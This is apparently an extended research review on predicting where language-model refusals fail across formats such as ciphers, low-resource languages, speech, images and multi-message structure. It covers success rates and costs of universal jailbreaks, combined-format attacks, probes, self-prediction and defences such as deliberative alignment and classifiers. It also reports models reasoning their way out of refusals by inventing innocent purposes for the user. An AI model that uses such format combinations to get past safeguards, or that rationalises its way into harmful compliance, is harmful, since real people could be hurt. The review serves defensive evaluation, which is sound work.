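|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's variants succeeded far more often than random ones, but the two sets' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and area for Grok and Gemini. A random sample of old parts would therefore have predicted where the expert would do best. This is closer to a usable forecast than the rebuilding test, and fairly cheap, at an estimated $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok and $278 on Gemini. But the expert used the same 67 parts, so we can't tell from the correlation whether somebody with a new technique would find the same weaknesses.

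Although none of the 1,000 random variants was a universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or some 300,000 of the 100 million. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They also tested each company's whole system, including any filters around the model, so their results don't show whether the model's own refusal extends to the combinations.

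### Which combinations to test

If techniques that fail alone can succeed together, testing formats one at a time can give false reassurance. A model may refuse harmful requests that are in Zulu, spoken, or split across several messages, but still answer one that combines all three. Timm and colleagues therefore advise developers to test combinations, including multilingual, encoded and multimodal ones.

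Software engineers face the same problem and often use a *covering array*, a short list of tests in which every pair of settings appears at least once. *TestifAI* (2026), which concerns the testing of neural networks, explains that the method assumes most failures involve only a few interacting factors. Three choices with two settings each have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

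| Test | Language | Channel | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Typed | One message |
| 2 | English | Spoken | Several messages |
| 3 | Zulu | Typed | Several messages |
| 4 | Zulu | Spoken | One message |

The number of tests saved grows quickly as choices are added. Ten such choices have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair. The assumption holds up well for ordinary software. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs could find more than 90% of failures.

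A covering array works if a dangerous pair causes a failure whatever else is in the test. This assumption probably fits language models less well, because an extra format can hide the failure by making the request unreadable. Timm and colleagues allowed only one transformation per variant for this reason. Testing each pair of formats by itself is safer. Ten formats make 45 pairs, which is manageable, and quickly checking whether the model can read harmless requests in each pair would rule some out. This approach would miss failures that need three formats at once.

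A list of untested pairs can also serve as a set of forecasts. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* proposes cataloguing attacks by component, so that unseen combinations become hypotheses to test. A developer could record an expected success rate for each pair before testing it, which would avoid the hindsight involved in reconstructing attacks that are already known.

Any such list depends on which parts have become public. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry test, uses published attacks in eight categories and, by design, develops no new ones. A model that passes has resisted a selection of known mechanisms, but attackers have good reason to keep their most effective techniques unpublished.

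## Can small tests or internal signals reveal a gap in advance?

A developer can examine a model for weaknesses before anyone has published an attack. Researchers have tried looking for near-failures in small tests and warning signs in the model's internal state, comparing the model with others that behave like it, and asking it what it would refuse.

### Projecting from a small sample

A test of 1,000 harmful requests may produce no harmful answers, but some may appear once the public sends millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the worst case among those later requests. A model's answers to the same request vary, so each request has a probability of producing a harmful answer even if the model refused it in the test.

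The researchers first estimate this *elicitation probability*, p, for every request in the test. They convert it to a score that rises with p:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as floods, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line at the top of the range. The highest score among n requests should be roughly the one that a share 1/n of requests exceed. Setting S to 1/n gives

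highest score ≈ −(log n + b) / a

Since a is negative, the highest score grows with n.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. On a line through these two points, the highest score rises by about 0.41 for every tenfold increase in requests.

| Number of requests | Basis | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability |
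|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Test | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | Test | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | Projection | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | Projection | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | Projection | −1.00 | 6.5% |

With one answer per request, the test would almost certainly have found nothing. The most effective of a million similar requests is projected to work about one time in 15.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with making dangerous substances, using two Claude models and their base models. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they projected from 900 requests to 90,000. But the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third were too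 low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each request and looked for useful content anywhere in them. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would pass 50%.

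Anyone who can send a model the same request hundreds of times can use this method, though at some expense. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made it cheaper for people who have the model's weights. They alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration:

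estimated probability = average of [ h(x) × P_original(x) / P_altered(x) ]

h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways. The rewording alone could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the probability rose from about one in 7 million to one in 700. Researchers who compare two formats using a single wording of each request could therefore mistake an effect of wording for an effect of format.

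### When the sample leaves out a format

The projection assumes that later requests resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and say they did not study what happens when it fails. It fails when requests arrive in a new format. In the example above, suppose 1% of the next 10,000 requests are spoken, and the model has a 50% chance of answering some of them. The highest probability of an answer would then be at least 50% instead of the projected 0.2%, and no analysis of 1,000 typed requests could have revealed this.

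Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the problem occurs in practice as well as in theory. For real user messages marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They attribute errors of this kind partly to rare types of input that the test misses. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of missing them all, but the 891 later prompts usually contained at least one. When they drew the test only from the mildest family of prompts and the later prompts from other families, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

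Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which cut the squared error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. The training worked about as well when the test and the later prompts came from different families, but only because it included samples of both. A developer can't include samples of a format that nobody has thought of.

Of the three forecasting tasks, projection is most useful for ranking known formats on a new model. A developer could test 1,000 requests in each format and make a separate projection for each, which might reveal a difference between two formats even if neither produced a harmful answer in the test. Jones and colleagues made a similar comparison when they forecast which of two models would write the more effective attack for a fixed budget. They chose correctly in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always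 picking the more frequent winner. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly in 79% of cases. For a known format in a new modality, the method works only once the model accepts that modality. It cannot help identify an untried format, because there are no requests to sample.

### Reading success from the internal state

A developer with access to a model's internal state might be able to spot trouble without generating any answers. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the internal state as its input. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed. The simplest kind calculates

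P(success) = σ(w · x + w₀)

where x is the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, w and w₀ are learned weights, and σ turns the result into a probability.

They ran 10,800 attempts, drawn from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, on five open-weight models. They balanced successes and failures so that guessing would be right half the time. On new examples of attack methods included in the probes' training data, accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

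Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks, left each one out of training in turn, and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy typically fell below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The main exception was a Mistral model without specific safety tuning. The attacks included tactics written in plain English as well as character substitutions, so the experiment tested more than new formats. But a forecaster assessing an untried format also has no examples of it to learn from, and a probe that does worse than guessing would direct testers to the wrong requests.

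In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about what attacks have in common. They measured the average change that each type of jailbreak makes to a model's internal state. Subtracting the change for one type often stopped jailbreaks of other types from working, which suggests a shared mechanism. Both findings can be true if a shared component is enough to build a defence on, while the components that differ still determine which attempts succeed. Ball and colleagues excluded their collection's encoded requests, so their evidence for a shared mechanism doesn't cover ciphers.

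### A harmfulness score can rank attacks backwards

Training a probe to predict whether attacks succeed requires many attacks with known outcomes. It would be easier to train the probe to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then treat harmful requests with high scores as the dangerous ones. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a score predicts successful attacks.

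In one experiment, researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each both plainly and inside a jailbreak wrapper. A probe that scored the model's internal signals separated harmful from harmless plain requests with an AUC of 0.936, where 0.5 is guessing. Wrapping raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 5% to 27% but lowered the AUC to 0.803, so the probe was less accurate in the format where the model was more likely to give harmful answers.

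Among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, the score's AUC for predicting success was 0.220, meaning that a randomly chosen successful attack scored higher than a randomly chosen failed one only 22% of the time. The researchers also used the score as a filter, with a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless requests. The filter blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones.

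A likely reason is that the model refuses when it detects harm, so a wrapper that hides the harm lowers both the score and the chance of refusal. Luo and colleagues offer a related explanation as a hypothesis. The explanation also fits Aziz and colleagues' results for low-resource languages.

Reading the score backwards would give an AUC of 0.78 on Llama, but only 0.51 on the Mistral model in the same study, which already answered most of the plain harmful requests. Measuring how far the score falls when a request changes form works no better. When Luo and colleagues ranked attacks by that fall, the AUC was 0.421, fairly close to guessing, and Ball and colleagues found no clear relationship between the size of the fall and an attack's success.

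Luo and colleagues did find useful information in the same internal state when they trained the probe on outcomes. The AUC for wrapped harmful requests rose to 0.930, and it was 0.875 for a family of wrappers left out of training. This looks better than Kirch and colleagues' result, but the wrappers were all templates around a shared set of requests, and Luo and colleagues don't claim that the probe would transfer to a different kind of attack. On a more varied set of real-world jailbreaks, the AUC was 0.725. The labels are also uncertain, since a second judge agreed that only 14 of the 27 attacks labeled as successes had succeeded.

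Their encoding experiment is the most relevant to formats. When they encoded only the harmful requests, the internal harmfulness score seemed to work, with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.89. But a simple measure of character variety reached 0.997 or above, because it could detect the encoding without any information about harm. When they encoded the harmless requests too, the harmfulness score's AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 for Base64 and two letter-shift ciphers. Chinese and French translations reduced it less, from 0.985 to about 0.80 and 0.78, respectively.

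A fall to 0.50 could be a warning of a format gap, or the model may be unable to read the request. The second explanation is quite likely here, because Llama 3.1 8B could decode few ciphers in Handa and colleagues' tests. A developer would need to run a reading test alongside the probe to tell which.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, also separate harmful requests from harmful answers. Their probe predicted from the prompt alone whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer unsafely, with an AUC of 0.983 on requests that were new to the probe but familiar in form. For three other models, the AUC was between 0.889 and 0.938. Older probes in the same study scored near chance on requests that mixed languages, and adding ten languages to the training data did not help.

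Probes are therefore mainly useful for ranking known formats. Li and colleagues found that reading a prompt takes about 1.2% of the compute needed to generate an answer and judge it, so a developer could screen far more requests with a probe. A probe may also keep working after a model update. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept their accuracy on a base model's successors, although a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another. Like representation distance, probes require access to the model's internals. A developer would need some labelled results in a new modality before trusting probes there, and the tests on held-out attacks give little reason to trust them on an untried format.

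### Borrowing results from similar models

Outsiders can't read a commercial model's internal state, but they can compare its answers with those of models that somebody has already tested. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* applies this idea to 82 models from 24 providers. The method sends the same m prompts to every model and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two models is

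D = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / √m

where μ₁ and μ₂ contain the numbers for all of each model's answers. The researchers predict a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of its neighbours, and combine that with the rate they observe on the few prompts they sent:

predicted rate = α × observed rate + (1 − α) × rate predicted from neighbours

The weight α was 17% on average with one prompt and 84% with 50.

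The researchers tested the method by using it to identify the most vulnerable quarter of the models. They scored its ranking by the share of top-ranked models that were truly in that quarter, averaged over different cut-offs. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.25. The method scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with 50, whereas a full evaluation uses 2,622.

With 50 prompts, though, nearly all of this accuracy came from the new model's own answers. Adding the neighbours reduced the average error in the predicted rate by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 5 points with five prompts. Harmless prompts placed the models about as well as a typical category of harmful prompts, so a forecaster could make a rough estimate without sending harmful ones.

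A forecaster could rank known formats instead of whole models by repeating the calculation for each format, using stored answers and success rates from older models. This needs only ordinary access to the new model. The method could also cover a known format in a new modality if other companies' models already accept that modality, but there are no earlier results to use for an untried format.

Similar models may also fail on different attacks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues started with 75 small pretrained models, three for each of 25 datasets, with different random seeds. The seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs, each in a different order, and measured how often the resulting 150 models failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak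 prompts.

| What differs between two models | Correlation of results, prompt by prompt |
|---|---|
| Order of safety training only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed as well | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and dataset as well | 0.779 |

Of 91 attack templates, the same one was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretrained model, compared with 27% of pairs that shared only a dataset.

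Despite that result, tests on an old model can help with forecasting. The top tenth of prompts on one model still worked about 93% as often on a model from another pretraining run on the same data, so a template that had worked nearly as well often replaced the best one. An average over all the requests in a format should be steadier than the ranking of single templates, though Chang and colleagues didn't test this. Their models had at most a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Old results are probably a better guide when a company has only repeated the safety training than when it has pretrained a new model.

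### Asking the model what it would refuse

The easiest method is to ask the model. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each request, then sent the same request in a new conversation and compared the response with the prediction. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm, each in three wordings. The table shows how often the predictions were right, overall and by how often the model refused the different wordings.

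| Model | All requests | Rarely refused | Sometimes refused | Often refused | Nearly always refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 96.4% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 98.9% |

The overall figures are high partly because many of the requests were easy to predict. Two thirds came from the three lowest levels of harm, and even at the third level the models refused only 0.3% of the time. The middle columns are a harder test because they mostly cover requests that a model refused in one or two of the three wordings. For those requests, always guessing the model's more common response would be right about 67% of the time. The Claude models did somewhat better than that, GPT-5.2 about the same, and Llama no better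 or worse.

Llama could distinguish the requests it would refuse from the others nearly as well as Claude Sonnet 4, but it predicted refusal far too often. Confidence ratings helped for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave the highest rating for 85% of requests and was right in 98.3% of those cases. They were less useful for GPT-5.2, which gave the highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions. GPT-5.2's accuracy also depended on the definition of refusal. It fell from 88.9% to 56.8% when Gondil stopped counting partial refusals.

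Self-prediction needs only ordinary chat access and could in principle serve all three tasks, since a tester can ask about a format that nobody has used yet. But Gondil varied the topic, wording and level of harm, not the format, and there is reason to expect worse results for formats. Asking a model whether it would refuse a request directs it to the request's meaning, much as rewriting requests in their usual script seems to have done for Bin Safi's models. The model might then correctly classify the request as one to refuse, but still answer it when it is sent without the question. Claude Sonnet 4 erred mostly in this direction, predicting 60 refusals that did not happen and missing only three that did. A tester can confirm a predicted refusal only by sending the request in the new format.

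## Can safety training cover formats it has never seen?

Forecasts based on past gaps are reliable only if refusal spreads to unfamiliar formats about as well as it did in earlier models, and a new training method could change that. Since late 2024, researchers have tried several ways of making a model respond to what a request means, whatever its format. Developers have also added checks outside the model that don't depend on its refusals.

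An "unseen" format can be missing from the safety data alone or from all of a model's training. In 2023, Base64 was probably missing only from the safety data. A cipher that a user invents today is missing from all of the training, and the model can read it only if the user explains it or a tool decodes it. A method that works on Base64 may therefore fail on the invented cipher.

### Teaching the model the rules

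In ordinary safety training, a model trains on examples of good answers and has to infer the rules behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the rules directly. OpenAI used it for o1 and its other o-series models, which write out a *chain of thought*, working through a problem in words before answering.

OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave the model requests together with the relevant safety rules and collected chains of thought that applied the rules. A second model with access to the rules filtered out poor examples. OpenAI deleted the rules from the prompts and trained the first model on the remaining examples, so that it learned to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, the second model scored new answers against the rules, and OpenAI trained the first model further to favour answers with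 high scores.

One published chain of thought shows why this might help with formats. A user encoded a request for help avoiding the police in a letter-shift cipher and told o1 not to print the decoded text. The model decoded the request in its chain of thought, compared it with OpenAI's policy and refused. Similarly, Bin Safi's small models usually refused more often after rewriting a request in its normal script.

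OpenAI also tested encoded and non-English requests after leaving both out of the safety data. It reported strong generalization to unfamiliar cases, but its announcement gives no success rates for this test. The model's pretraining data almost certainly included the languages and common ciphers, so the result applies only to formats that are absent from the safety data but present in pretraining. General caution doesn't seem to explain the result, because OpenAI found that o1 avoided harmful answers better than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless requests.

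*On Deliberative Alignment*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were essentially designed for models without deliberative alignment training. Attackers could develop new jailbreaks aimed at the chain of thought.

### Where reasoning falls short

Later work supports the basic idea. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, a 2025 paper, reports that training a model to reason about safety guidelines on every request significantly improved its resistance to unfamiliar attacks. But the model has to reason in a form it handles well. *All Code, No Thought* tested up to ten models on 28 ciphers. Models could translate ciphered text into English accurately, yet their accuracy on maths problems could drop significantly when they had to reason in the cipher. They reasoned better in ciphers that were common in pretraining data. A model may therefore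 apply its safety rules more reliably when it decodes a rare cipher and thinks in English than when it has to think in the cipher.

Languages raise the same problem, because developers often train reasoning models to think in the language of the request. If all the safety reasoning in training was in English, a model answering a request in Swahili has to apply the rules in a language it never practised them in. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, a small BlueDot Impact project, found that translating both the requests and the chains of thought worked better than training in English alone.

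Reasoning can also weaken refusal. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) found that models trained to reason about harmless maths or code problems began to reason their way out of refusing. Some made up an innocent purpose for the user and then complied. *EMNLP* (2025) tested models playing a teacher, and found that switching on Qwen3-235B's reasoning mode raised its rate of harmful responses in English from 68% to 89%.

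Those two studies changed how the models reasoned, not the input format, but open reasoning models have format gaps too. For instance, a blank image made the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B refuse less and the non-thinking version refuse more. A forecaster should therefore expect smaller gaps only if a model's safety training used its reasoning, preferably in the language or modality in question.

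Broader attempts to shape a model's character have also generalized unevenly. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, extra training on documents about well-behaved AI improved behaviour close to the training data, but the effect disappeared on agent tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues instead rewarded good behaviour in realistic situations. OpenAI reports that this carried over to unrelated behaviour and made the models harder to steer with adversarial prompts. Neither project tested new input formats.

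### Harmless trick questions

In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn to look past the form of a request by practising on harmless trick questions. One such question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model may recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there.

The training used 72,000 questions from Ruozhiba, a Chinese online community. A frozen copy of the model received each question with an explanation of the trap in it. The model being trained received only the question and wrote its own answer, and the training moved its word probabilities towards those of the frozen copy.

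Their theory divides a request into its meaning, z, and its surface form, n, and approximates the model's internal state as

h = Wz + Vn

W and V determine how strongly the state depends on each. A *wrapper* changes the form of a request and leaves its meaning alone. The first proposition limits how far, on average, a wrapper can shift the internal state:

average shift ≤ ρ × [ (cos α / κ) × √(E / μ) + L × sin α ]

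Here ρ is the size of the change in form. The angle α is 0° if the trick questions vary the form in the same directions as the wrapper does, and 90° if they never vary it in those directions. E is the model's remaining error on the trick questions. κ measures how much the questions vary the form in the direction they cover least, and μ is the same measure for meaning. L is the model's sensitivity to changes in form that the questions do not cover.

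Suppose ρ, κ and μ are all 1, E is 0.04 and L is 2. The limit is 0.2 at 0° and 2 at 90°. It is already 1.17 at 30° because even a modest uncovered part of the change can have a large effect. More practice on trick questions should lower E, but it might not lower L.

The second proposition converts the shift into a risk of error. It assumes that the model refuses when a weighted sum of its internal state passes a threshold:

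P(wrong decision when wrapped) ≤ P(plain margin ≤ γ) + (‖β‖ / γ) × average shift

The plain margin is how far the unwrapped request lies on the correct side of the threshold, β contains the weights, and γ is any positive number. The model can get a wrapped request wrong only if it already got the plain version wrong, the plain version was close to the threshold, or the wrapper moved the request a long way. The limit applies both to harmless requests that the model refuses and to harmful requests that it answers.

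The proof holds only under strict conditions: the linear approximation must hold, and the wrapper must preserve the meaning exactly. Within each type of trick question, the form must also be a linear function of the meaning, and the meaning must vary in every direction. These conditions are unlikely to hold for a cipher the model cannot read, because the model's internal state cannot reflect a meaning it has not worked out.

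The propositions may guarantee almost nothing for readable formats either. Trick questions vary wording and premises in ordinary writing, so Base64 or speech probably changes the form in directions the trick questions never covered. Wang and colleagues did not measure α or the other geometric quantities, and they treat the theory as a qualitative explanation.

They tested three open-weight models of four to eight billion parameters on three sets of harmful requests. Strata-Sword has 200 direct requests and 500 disguised ones, WildJailbreak has 2,000 disguised requests, and SafeDialBench consists of conversations. The table shows the percentage of answers that were unsafe or controversial, averaged over the three models. The last column shows the percentage of requests refused on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

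| Added training | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak | SafeDialBench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 80.7 | 61.3 | 4.3 |
| Trick questions | 40.0 | 61.0 | 57.3 | 2.8 |
| Safety examples | 30.4 | 74.0 | 55.7 | 6.9 |
| Trick questions, then safety examples | 19.7 | 55.7 | 48.7 | 8.5 |

Trick questions alone lowered the rate by an average of 9.2 points across the three tests, slightly more than about 5,000 safety examples did. They also reduced wrong refusals, whereas the safety examples increased them. Putting the trick questions before the safety examples lowered the rate by a further 12 points but led to about four more refusals among the 250 harmless requests.

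However, Wang and colleagues did not train a model in the same way on ordinary questions, so some of the effect attributed to the trick questions may come from the training method. They also kept 681 safety-related questions in the data and ran each training configuration only once per model.

Another model read the chains of thought without knowing which training had produced them. Among models with safety training, earlier practice on trick questions made a difference of less than two percentage points in how often they worked out what a disguised request was asking for. But it raised by 14 to 16 points the share of cases in which they also applied a safety rule before planning anything harmful. The practice apparently made the models better at acting on what they already understood. This fits Aziz and colleagues' results for low-resource languages better than it fits the idea that the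 models learned to recognize disguised requests.

Trick questions helped less when the safety training was stronger. SInternal, a method that trains a model to check its own answers, brought the average rate down to 17.4% without trick questions and 15.1% with them. Wrong refusals fell from 4.2% to 3.1%. Two of the nine combinations of model and test got worse. SInternal's training also used requests from the WildJailbreak collection, so that test was less new to these models.

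Consistency training pursues the same goal more directly. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model to give the jailbroken version of a request the same refusal it gives to the plain version, using 100 requests paired with known jailbreaks. This method therefore needs examples of attacks, unlike the trick-question approach. But the models in the trick-question study accept only text, and each test combines many kinds of disguise, so the results are weak evidence for predicting smaller gaps in speech or images.

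### Simulating attacks inside the model

A developer could also train on the internal states that attacks produce instead of the requests themselves. *Steering Beyond the Support*, a 2026 paper, does this without examples of jailbreaks. It starts from the internal states of harmful requests that the model refuses and pushes them in many directions to simulate states in which the model would comply. It then trains a small steering mechanism to move these states back towards refusal while leaving the states of harmless requests alone. The two steps alternate, so the mechanism keeps training on new simulated attacks.

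Across three models and six families of jailbreak, attacks mostly succeeded less than 5% of the time. As training went on, the simulated states also covered more of the states that real jailbreaks produce. In principle, the method could cover a format nobody has tried, if it moves the internal state in one of the simulated directions.

But image tokens can lie very far from text tokens, so simulations that start from typed requests may never reach them. A format missing from all training creates a different problem. Luo and colleagues' harmfulness score could not separate harmful from harmless requests once both were encoded. A steering mechanism that relied on a similar signal would have to let both through or refuse both.

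The lay summary describes responses to normal requests as largely unchanged but gives no rate of wrong refusals. That rate can be high for steering methods in unfamiliar formats. Aziz and colleagues gave two earlier methods, AdaSteer and CAST, 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. AdaSteer refused so many harmless requests that its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests differed by only 6.8 percentage points. The difference for CAST was 33.6 points, but it still refused too few harmful requests.

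### Checks outside the model

A developer can convert every input to plain text and judge that text, instead of extending the model's own refusals to new formats. One system transcribes speech, extracts writing from images, translates foreign languages and decodes ciphers, and a safety filter checks the result. Broomfield and colleagues' guardrail did this for changes of structure. Wang and colleagues cite a related defence that reduces a disguised request to a few possible aims and then judges those.

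The converter needs to be able to read a format, but it does not need safety training in it. Conversion therefore covers, by design, formats that appear in other training data but not in the safety data. To read an invented cipher, the converter also needs the user's explanation of it, which may have come several messages earlier. If a developer uses a weak converter to save money, the assistant may be able to read formats that the converter can't, and an attacker would look for those.

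Alternatively, a developer can train a classifier on the original inputs. The developer translates and re-encodes harmful and harmless requests, then trains the classifier to give every version of a request the same label. Anthropic trained the constitutional classifiers it introduced in 2025 partly on translated examples. The table lists what to expect from each approach, based on how it works.

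| Input | Conversion to plain text | Classifier on the original input |
|---|---|---|
| Common cipher or language | Works if the converter can read it | Works if the training examples include it or something close |
| Cipher invented in the conversation | Works if the converter also sees the explanation | Likely to miss it |
| Screenshot of text or plain speech | Works, apart from transcription errors | Needs image or audio examples |
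| Tone of voice or background speech | Lost unless the converter describes it | Can use it after training on audio |
| Layout or small visual details | Mostly lost | Can use them after training on images |
| Text that only a tool can decrypt | Needs the same tool | Cannot read it |

A better description can recover some of what conversion loses, as the written sound cues in *VoxSafeBench* did. But the converter has to identify which sounds or details matter, and the captions in *When Helpers Become Hazards* often left them out.

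A classifier may also generalize beyond its training examples, as Neuwinger and colleagues' multilingual training did to most held-out languages. But they trained the assistant rather than a classifier and used only written text, so their result gives little reason to expect a text classifier to handle audio.

Both approaches can wrongly block harmless requests. Broomfield and colleagues' rewriting step raised GPT-4o's rate of wrong refusals by four percentage points. For classifiers, it matters a lot whether the harmless examples are re-encoded too. If only the harmful ones are in cipher, a classifier can score well by treating every cipher as harmful. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a simple count of character variety scored well this way.

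The overall false-alarm rate can hide this mistake. Suppose that 0.5% of harmless requests arrive in Swahili and the classifier blocks a fifth of them. The overall rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, although the product has become much less useful to Swahili speakers. A developer who adds a format to the classifier's training should therefore report the false-alarm rate for that format separately.

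## How do the predictors score on the past record, and what do they forecast now?

A developer deciding which formats to add to safety training, or to a classifier, needs to know which predictor to trust. So far, each predictor has been tested with different models, requests and judges. The predictors could all be tested on the formats that have spread since 2023, but the published record of those formats is skewed.

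### What makes the record unfair

Researchers mostly publish attacks that work. If they try 100 formats, 20 of which open a gap, and publish 90% of the successful attacks and 10% of the unsuccessful ones, the literature will include 18 formats that opened a gap and eight in which refusal held. Gaps would then appear in 69% of the published formats but only 20% of all the formats tried. These publication rates are hypothetical, because nobody counts abandoned attacks. But whenever successful attacks are published more often than unsuccessful ones, a forecaster who expects every format to open a gap will look better informed than they are.

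Reporting can also hide part of a gap, because most attacks have settings and papers often give the result for only one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the best single setting with all the tested settings combined, for two families of attack on three models. The success rate was 18 to 33 percentage points higher when success under any setting counted than with the best setting alone.

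Success rates from different papers often measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues note that nobody would compare three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another, and comparing success rates that allow different numbers of attempts has the same problem. On one model that Nguyen and colleagues tested, rewording requests had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than setting them in a story. When the researchers put the same limit on answers for both attacks and cut the number of rewording searches, rewording fell 50 points behind. A predictor could rank these attacks correctly under one set of rules and wrongly under the other.

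Developers also read the papers and patch the weaknesses they find there, so a format's success rate in 2024 partly reflects what researchers published in 2023. Patches seldom close a gap permanently, though, since most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected in 2026 still used ciphers.

### Scoring a forecast

The rank correlation used earlier for languages measures whether a forecaster put the formats in the right order. The *Brier score* measures how good the stated probabilities were:

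Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if a gap appeared and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. In the invented example below, a gap counts if it is at least ten percentage points. The naive forecaster gives every new format a 90% chance of failing at first.

| Format | Forecast | Measured gap | Outcome | Squared error | Naive squared error |
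|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 0.70 | 22 points | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Several pictures | 0.60 | 15 points | 1 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Screenshot | 0.40 | 3 points | 0 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Letter-shift cipher | 0.30 | 12 points | 1 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Plain speech | 0.10 | 1 point | 0 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.18** | **0.33** |

The forecaster ordered nine of the ten pairs of formats correctly, for a rank correlation of 0.8. The naive forecaster did not rank the formats. A stronger baseline uses the overall failure rate of about 60% as the forecast for all five formats, which gives a Brier score of 0.24.

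Five formats can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those rankings score 0.8 or better, so a random ranking has about a 4% chance of scoring that well. A researcher who tries five unrelated predictors and reports the best one has a 19% chance of getting such a score by luck.

### Two naive forecasts

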